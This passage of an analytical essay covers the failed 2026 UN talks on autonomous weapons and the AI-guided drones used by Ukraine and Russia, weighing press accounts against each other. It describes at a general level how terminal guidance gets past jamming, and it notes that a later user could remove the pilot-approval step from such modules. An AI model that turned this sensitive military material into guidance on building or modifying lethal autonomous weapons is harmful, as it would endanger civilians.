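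Both sides accept that a commander must answer for an unlawful attack. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that "you cannot hold a machine accountable" and that the commander remains responsible. An opponent of new law can agree with her and conclude that using an unpredictable weapon is already illegal. How much a commander must know and control is a harder question, and existing law does not specify this in any detail. If each government sets its own standard, one that wants to use the weapons widely has an incentive to set it low.

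This disagreement also shaped the drafting. One version of the mandate suggested that a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". A state that sincerely thinks the law is sufficient should find it fairly easy to accept a restatement. Russian and American resistance to binding text suggests that they also want to keep their options open, as the Associated Press explained it. Russia and the United States could reasonably reply that treaty drafters rarely stop at restating the law.

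Hinds also made the campaigners' moral argument, saying that letting an algorithm determine who lives and dies crosses a "moral red line". A treaty could prohibit this, whereas a clarification of the rules about civilian casualties would not address it.

The two sides also disagreed about speed. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The American proposal would have taken four times as long and produced guidelines rather than a treaty. The difference in speed matters if Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute is right that criminal groups and individuals can buy or build some of these weapons. However, a treaty among states would do the least to stop those users.

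### The Guardian's reports and other accounts

The Guardian's second report, of 21 November, is also cited here through Bot Mutiny, a site that summarises news about AI, so some of the wording below may be Bot Mutiny's rather than the newspaper's. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the Guardian wrote that talks on a negotiating mandate for a binding treaty collapsed just before 5 am. The word "collapse" is evidently the Guardian's own, since it also appears in the article's web address.

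Some other outlets described the same night in milder terms. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that the effort to set firm rules had stalled and that the talks would continue for two more years. It also included Nakamitsu's remark that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. NPR reported a compromise that tired negotiators thought better than nothing and that one campaigner called a "nothing burger". But Deen's headline for Inter Press Service, which used the phrase "dead end", was at least as bleak as the Guardian's.

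"Collapse" is accurate for the binding mandate, which most states had come for, but misleading for the talks as a whole, because they continue with a new task and a target date. The Guardian did report the weaker mandate and that it "may not carry any legal obligations". Bot Mutiny's summary omits the 2028 target date, without which a reader would find it hard to judge how much the conference had put off.

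The accounts differ more over who was to blame. On 6 November the Guardian reported that Russia and the United States were leading the resistance. Two weeks later it singled out Russia for "uniquely obstructive stalling tactics", while diplomats told the paper that the Americans had sought a statement everyone could accept. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also named only Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers "like the US and Russia". The Associated Press quoted activists who accused both countries, but wrote that advocacy groups blamed the obstruction largely on Russia. Løvold named both countries in his headline but only Russia in his first sentence.

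These versions can be reconciled. Russia held up the agenda and made the last objection, so it is fair to say that it blocked the word "negotiate". But by then the majority had already dropped the promise of a binding treaty from the text to win over the United States as well as Russia. The United States had voted against the resolution in October and asked for five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. American delegates may well have behaved better during the talks, as the Guardian's diplomatic sources said, while wanting much the same result. The Guardian's second report is therefore probably right about the tactics, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that Russia alone prevented a treaty.

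The Guardian's two reports appear to disagree about France and Germany. The first listed them among the 50 states calling for a strict mandate. The second, as Bot Mutiny paraphrased it, placed them with Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey among countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. The documentary record supports the first version. France and Germany were among more than 40 sponsors of a United Nations (2025) working paper on the talks. They had also joined the call that September to begin negotiations, while Britain had not, as Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* pointed out.

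The Associated Press, NPR and Løvold did not name France or Germany among the opponents, and according to the same summary the Guardian also reported that European and NATO states were willing to have a new protocol. The most likely explanation is that the Guardian or Bot Mutiny compressed several different positions into one list. However, France or Germany could have backed away in private during the week, or supported negotiations while hoping for a modest result.

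The Guardian's statement that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years also needs qualifying, because states adopted Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. That protocol mostly requires the parties to a conflict to clear unexploded munitions afterwards and does not forbid any weapon, so someone counting only limits on weapons could leave it out. The last such limits date from the mid-1990s, when states banned blinding lasers and tightened the rules on mines. The Guardian could have avoided the error by writing "no new limits on a weapon". The first report, if Bot Mutiny copied it faithfully, made a similar error when it said the UN discussions had lasted "nearly three years", which is roughly the length of the expert group's last mandate. The discussions were in their 14th year.

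Both reports also covered AI-enabled targeting, in which people still approve the targets. The Guardian wrote in the second report that Israel and the United States had used such systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. It cited investigative reports that the American military was aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One person approving 1,000 targets an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each, and a hundred people sharing the work would have six minutes. At that pace human approval can become a formality, which the demand for meaningful human control is meant to prevent.

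But the comparison blurs what the states in Geneva were debating. According to the Guardian's first report, the expert group defined autonomous weapons as able to engage a target "without the need to refer the issue to a human being". Software that sends its suggestions to a person falls outside that definition, so even the strongest protocol under discussion might not have covered most of those strikes. The first report's example was the American bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 175 people. The Maven targeting system did not flag that the site had become a school, and neither did the people who reviewed the data. A ban on weapons that act without human approval would not have prevented the bombing, although a duty to check targets properly might have.

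Campaigners also blur the distinction between autonomous weapons and weapons that people control. In her response to the outcome of the talks, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, counted "AI in the targeting cycle" as autonomous weapons technology. NPR was more careful, writing that people still control the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, if only remotely.

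### Moving the talks elsewhere

Within hours of the talks ending without a vote, several campaigners had given up on the CCW. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold also concluded that states would have to pursue rules elsewhere. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate and renewed its call for binding law.

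After the talks failed in 2021, Fortune (2021) reported that some campaigners saw a "silver lining", because they could now move to a venue where a handful of states had no veto. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* carried the coalition's condemnation of that year's outcome. Five years later, the main talks were still at the same venue.

Supporters of a treaty could ask the General Assembly, which votes by majority, to open negotiations, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A group of willing governments could also negotiate on its own, as happened with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Supporters could also act within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had told states in August that they could use a procedural option if consensus failed. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, currently 65, can call a conference to consider a new protocol. That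 would get round a veto on starting negotiations, but Russia could still block the text if the conference kept to consensus.

A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would almost certainly be stronger, but Russia and the United States would almost certainly not join it. Campaigners answer that a ban can make a weapon disreputable even among countries that never sign. Past bans have had mixed results. The landmine treaty changed the behaviour of many armies, but several countries have recently withdrawn from it, as Swissinfo noted, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons are likely to be a harder case than landmines because armies expect to need them more.

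It is also unclear how many governments would follow. The 42 countries that Brazil spoke for in 2025 said they were ready for negotiations "within the CCW", and some may have supported a mandate because the result would bind the major military powers. Belgium, one of the seven sponsors of the fast timetable, warned in October that failure would weaken confidence in the convention, but did not say it would leave.

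## Drones with autonomous targeting in Ukraine

Engineers in Ukraine and Russia were automating parts of a drone pilot's job while diplomats in Geneva argued over a mandate. By the end of 2025, both armies used drones with some autonomous functions every day, though a person still chose the target in nearly every attack that reporters described. In two attacks that became public in 2026, one Ukrainian and one Russian, a person may not have chosen the target.

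### Why jamming led to autonomy

The usual attack drone at the front in Ukraine is a small quadcopter carrying explosives. A pilot in goggles watches its video and steers it into the target over radio links. A jammer floods those frequencies with noise, so the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. This tends to happen close to the target, because armies put jammers around their most valuable assets, such as command bunkers, artillery and air defences. Hills and the curve of the Earth also cut the links on long flights.

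C. J. Chivers spent 18 months visiting manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units for The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). He reported that pilots' falling success rates led Ukrainian engineers to look for ways around jamming. Some units now fly drones on fibre-optic cable, and others let onboard software finish the flight. According to Trench Art, short-range drones got this software on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones did in 2026.

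Russia also pursued autonomous targeting, but the early evidence is weak. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* found only promotional videos and Russian media reports to support the claim that the Lancet attack drone gained AI features in 2023. Later evidence is better because private investigators at Conflict Armament Research have examined downed Russian drones and found AI-enhanced weapons among them.

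### The four steps of an attack

A drone attack involves navigation, recognition, choice of target and final approach, and engineers can automate each of these separately. For navigation, software finds the drone's position without GPS by comparing the camera's view of roads and rivers with stored satellite images, according to a Ukrainian ministry quoted in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). For recognition, software labels shapes in the video as a tank or a truck and gives each label a probability. A person or software then chooses one object to attack. In the final approach, software tracks that object in the video and steers the drone into it.

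Terminal guidance automates a drone's final approach but leaves the choice of target to the pilot. The pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link works, and the drone keeps heading for it after the link fails. The Kyiv Independent described terminal guidance as fairly standard on Ukraine's small attack drones and said it relies on "fairly simple machine vision software".

Chivers watched the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics test its version, a module called Underdog that other manufacturers attach to their drones. A pilot put a square cursor over a moving car, selected "pixel lock" and lifted his hands from the controller. The drone dived at the car by itself until he took over at the last moment. For the next half-hour the driver could not escape it. Chivers noted that this was an easy trial, in daylight, at low speed, with one car and no trees or power lines in the way.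 The figures for the module's range, 400 metres at first and 2,000 by the summer of 2025, are less certain because they describe the company's own product and Chivers reported no independent test of them.

Of the four steps, choosing the target is the one the machine must take over for the drone to meet the definition Heyns used. Software could fly the drone to the area and mark every tank on the screen, but the weapon would still be under human control if a person picked the target.

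In practice, the pilot can have little say over the target, because approving one he cannot make out mostly means trusting the software. One user told Radio Svoboda that the AI picks out a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it when the pilot may not even see it (Martyshchenko, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*).

The reliability of AI targeting is disputed. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests the AI regularly missed targets, including tanks, that human pilots spotted. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, said its model identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure comes from a seller, and a model's confidence is not the same as its accuracy. The figure also doesn't measure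 how often the model would mistake a civilian lorry for a military one.

### The Bumblebee strike at Borysivka

The best-documented Ukrainian case is a 2025 strike on Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had found signs that a Russian drone team was using abandoned warehouses there. One pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jammers stopped both attacks. Another pilot, with the call sign Lipa, then tried with a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a secretive venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

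Lipa's navigator, Bober, checked the building against the camera image and a digital map and agreed that it was the target. Lipa locked on and flicked a switch, which released the drone from his control. The link failed during the descent, but the Bumblebee kept correcting its course and exploded against an outside wall. A second drone filmed the impact. Lipa said the Russians would now have to move, but Chivers could not establish whether the explosion hurt anyone.

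This was terminal guidance, since two people had chosen the building. They could no longer call off the attack, an ability many advocates of human control want to keep, but a gunner cannot recall a shell either. The more specific danger is that the software might switch from the chosen target to a similar object nearby. That was unlikely with an isolated building but would be a bigger worry with a car in traffic.

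Chivers took the figure of more than 1,000 Bumblebee combat flights from the manufacturer's pamphlet, so it may be exaggerated. But Russian intelligence, which had no reason to advertise the drone, also took it seriously in a report based on a captured Bumblebee. Drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

### The Guardian's reports

Michael Safi wrote about drone swarms for the Guardian in December 2019, when armed forces were still mostly experimenting with them. *Drone Swarms Go to War* now describes them as a "battlefield staple" in Ukraine, where small groups of drones run software from the American start-up Swarmer. The software lets the drones coordinate which will attack first and when, while people can still choose what the group attacks. Chivers was more cautious, calling networked drones "a step toward computer-managed swarms".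 So far, a cheap add-on that lets a single drone finish an attack has brought the larger change. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells vision modules for about $70, according to the Kyiv Independent.

In June 2025, the standfirst of The Guardian's *Killing machines* described Russian and Ukrainian drones as "cheap, scaleable and highly autonomous". Most specialists were finding less autonomy than this suggested. The same month, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, concluded that real autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield because the AI was not good enough. The Bumblebee, one of the most advanced drones in the war, still needed two people to pick out a warehouse.

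The headline's other claim, that the two countries were in a race to perfect pilotless drones, was sounder. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, told the Guardian, "We strive for full autonomy." Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* quotes the remark. The reporting is valuable because it put a senior minister on the record about the aim. It leaves open whether a person would still approve each target, and "autonomy" is ambiguous, since CSIS found that the Ukrainian military used "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems".

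On 3 June 2026, Dan Milmo and Aisha Down reported in the Guardian that David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, wanted future AI weapons such as drones to have a moral code. *Autonomous AI warfare* (2026) gives the headline in its reference list. Omand's idea resembles Arkin's "ethical governor" and poses the same problem for campaigners, because a weapon needs its own moral code only if people have let it make the decision. A week later, a Ukrainian manufacturer said that his country had already tried such a weapon.

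### The test near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports an account by drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs Aero Center. He said that in a single test two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. There they switched to a "Terminator mode", in which software looked for targets and attacked whatever it found, without anyone approving the individual attacks. If he is right, the drones were lethal autonomous weapons by any of the usual definitions, because people chose only where and when they would attack.

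The evidence that the drones killed two Russian soldiers is weaker than the evidence that they flew. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones went to look afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. This was the basis for concluding that the ten drones had killed them. But the area was among the most heavily contested on the front, and finding bodies later doesn't establish which weapon killed the soldiers. The public accounts also leave out how many of the ten drones hit anything, and what else they hit.

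Kokhanovskyy had reasons to promote the test. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* identified him as a supplier of the technology and placed his remarks at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He also wants Ukraine to relax its rules, and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a person only at the last step. The government has not confirmed the test. A Ukrainian commander said his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, which does not rule out a test by someone else.

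SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) placed the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but in mid-2024 the Russians were the ones attacking at Chasiv Yar. Either the date is imprecise or the article was referring to a local counter-attack.

Still, the story is plausible, because the engineering was feasible and the admission was awkward for a government that tells the UN it keeps people in charge. The test probably took place in some form, but the deaths are only an inference by one man with a stake in the matter.

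Several outlets reported it with more confidence than that, though the German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presented it as an arms producer's claim. Small Wars Journal's staff item *Line Crossed?* (2026) opened by stating that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, and Wilkins used the word in the headline *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*. Kokhanovskyy was the source of the claim, so he could not also confirm it. Two months later, Gerald Mako went back to "if confirmed" in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

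### Ukraine's rule and the drone in Zaporizhzhia

Ukraine's stated position is that a person must make the final decision to attack. The two articles in Small Wars Journal describe the rule differently. The June article says Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, while Mako says it bans any use of AI "during the final stage of target interception". Taken literally, Mako's version would ban terminal guidance, which Ukrainian units use daily and a ministry openly promotes, so the June version is probably more accurate. Neither article names a law or an order, and CSIS found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon on which to base such a rule.

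Kateryna Bondar of CSIS recalled in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that recognition software once classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but the military concluded that it could not delegate the targeting decision to software. Bondar described the human confirmation rule as more a safety measure than an ethical one. If so, the case for it will weaken as the software improves.

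Some products are already hard to reconcile with the rule. The founder of the Ukrainian company X-Drone told Chivers that it had trained software to hunt for a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it without a pilot. According to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of Chivers's article, the makers of some systems acknowledge that their products can attack soldiers without human input.

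The strongest physical evidence of a machine selecting its own target comes from a similar Russian weapon. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that the Russian military programmed in the approximate destination and left the software to select a target there, such as a propane tank. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) summarised their findings from a New York Times report. Ruberry wrote in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

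Bondar called the Nvidia chips in the wreckage the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI. But Nvidia replied that the chips have many uses and are easy to buy from resellers, so they mainly show what the drone could have run. The software is stronger evidence. Investigators recovered unencrypted data, including in-flight images, from drones that had failed to explode, and worked out from the code which objects the drones were meant to recognise. Although the investigators belong to one side in the war, other experts could check the wreckage and code, but not Kokhanovskyy's account.

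*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) simplifies what happened in its headline. The drone crashed into a wall before it reached the petrol station, and the published findings don't establish that the software had selected a tank by then. The deaths look like an accident during an autonomous attack. That is not reassuring, because there was no pilot to steer the drone away from the wall.

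### The wartime case and the objections

Those who defend Ukraine's use of these drones first cite the size of the Russian army. Fedorov told Chivers that Ukraine had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. The country is short of soldiers, and machines increasingly hold its front line, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’*. A drone developer in the National Guard told Euromaidan Press that autonomy would let one operator direct strikes on several targets at once. Pilots could also launch from farther away, which matters because a Russian unit called Rubicon specialises in killing them. Schmidt has argued that AI weapons might one day put an end to large ground invasions, though Newser pointed out that Richard Gatling made a similar promise for his rapid-fire gun.

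These arguments make a stronger case for terminal guidance than for letting a machine choose the target. If the pilot can see the target before the jamming starts, software only has to finish the flight. Machine choice helps most when the link fails before anyone has seen the target, or when one operator has too many drones to watch. Longer flights and fewer soldiers make both situations more common, which creates pressure to let machines choose targets. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that this pressure will displace human targeting completely. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

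Critics of the drones mostly repeat the objections that campaigners have made since 2013. Peter Asaro, the vice chair of Stop Killer Robots, raised the moral objection with Chivers, and Blanchard raised the one about civilians in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. The test near Chasiv Yar strengthens the second objection, because drones that attack anything in an area do not distinguish civilians from soldiers. Such an attack could be lawful only if the commander had good reason to think that no civilians were there.

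Accountability may also be harder to establish than Heyns expected in 2013, when he suggested that robots would leave a digital trail. Mako argued that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes an unlawful attack harder to prove and easier to deny. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia had evidence because some drones failed to explode and their data was not encrypted, but the Russian military can easily encrypt the data on future drones.

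The technology is also likely to spread. Armed groups have already used drones in at least nine African countries, according to Project Ploughshares, and Chivers noted that capable programmers anywhere could copy and modify Ukraine's inexpensive systems. A later user could remove the software step in a module like Underdog that requires the pilot's approval. Nazar Bigun, the physicist who co-founded NORDA Dynamics, visits a military cemetery in Lviv to remind himself why he builds Underdog. "I think we created the monster," he told Chivers. His company had supplied more than 50,000 of the modules to front-line units by the end of 2025.
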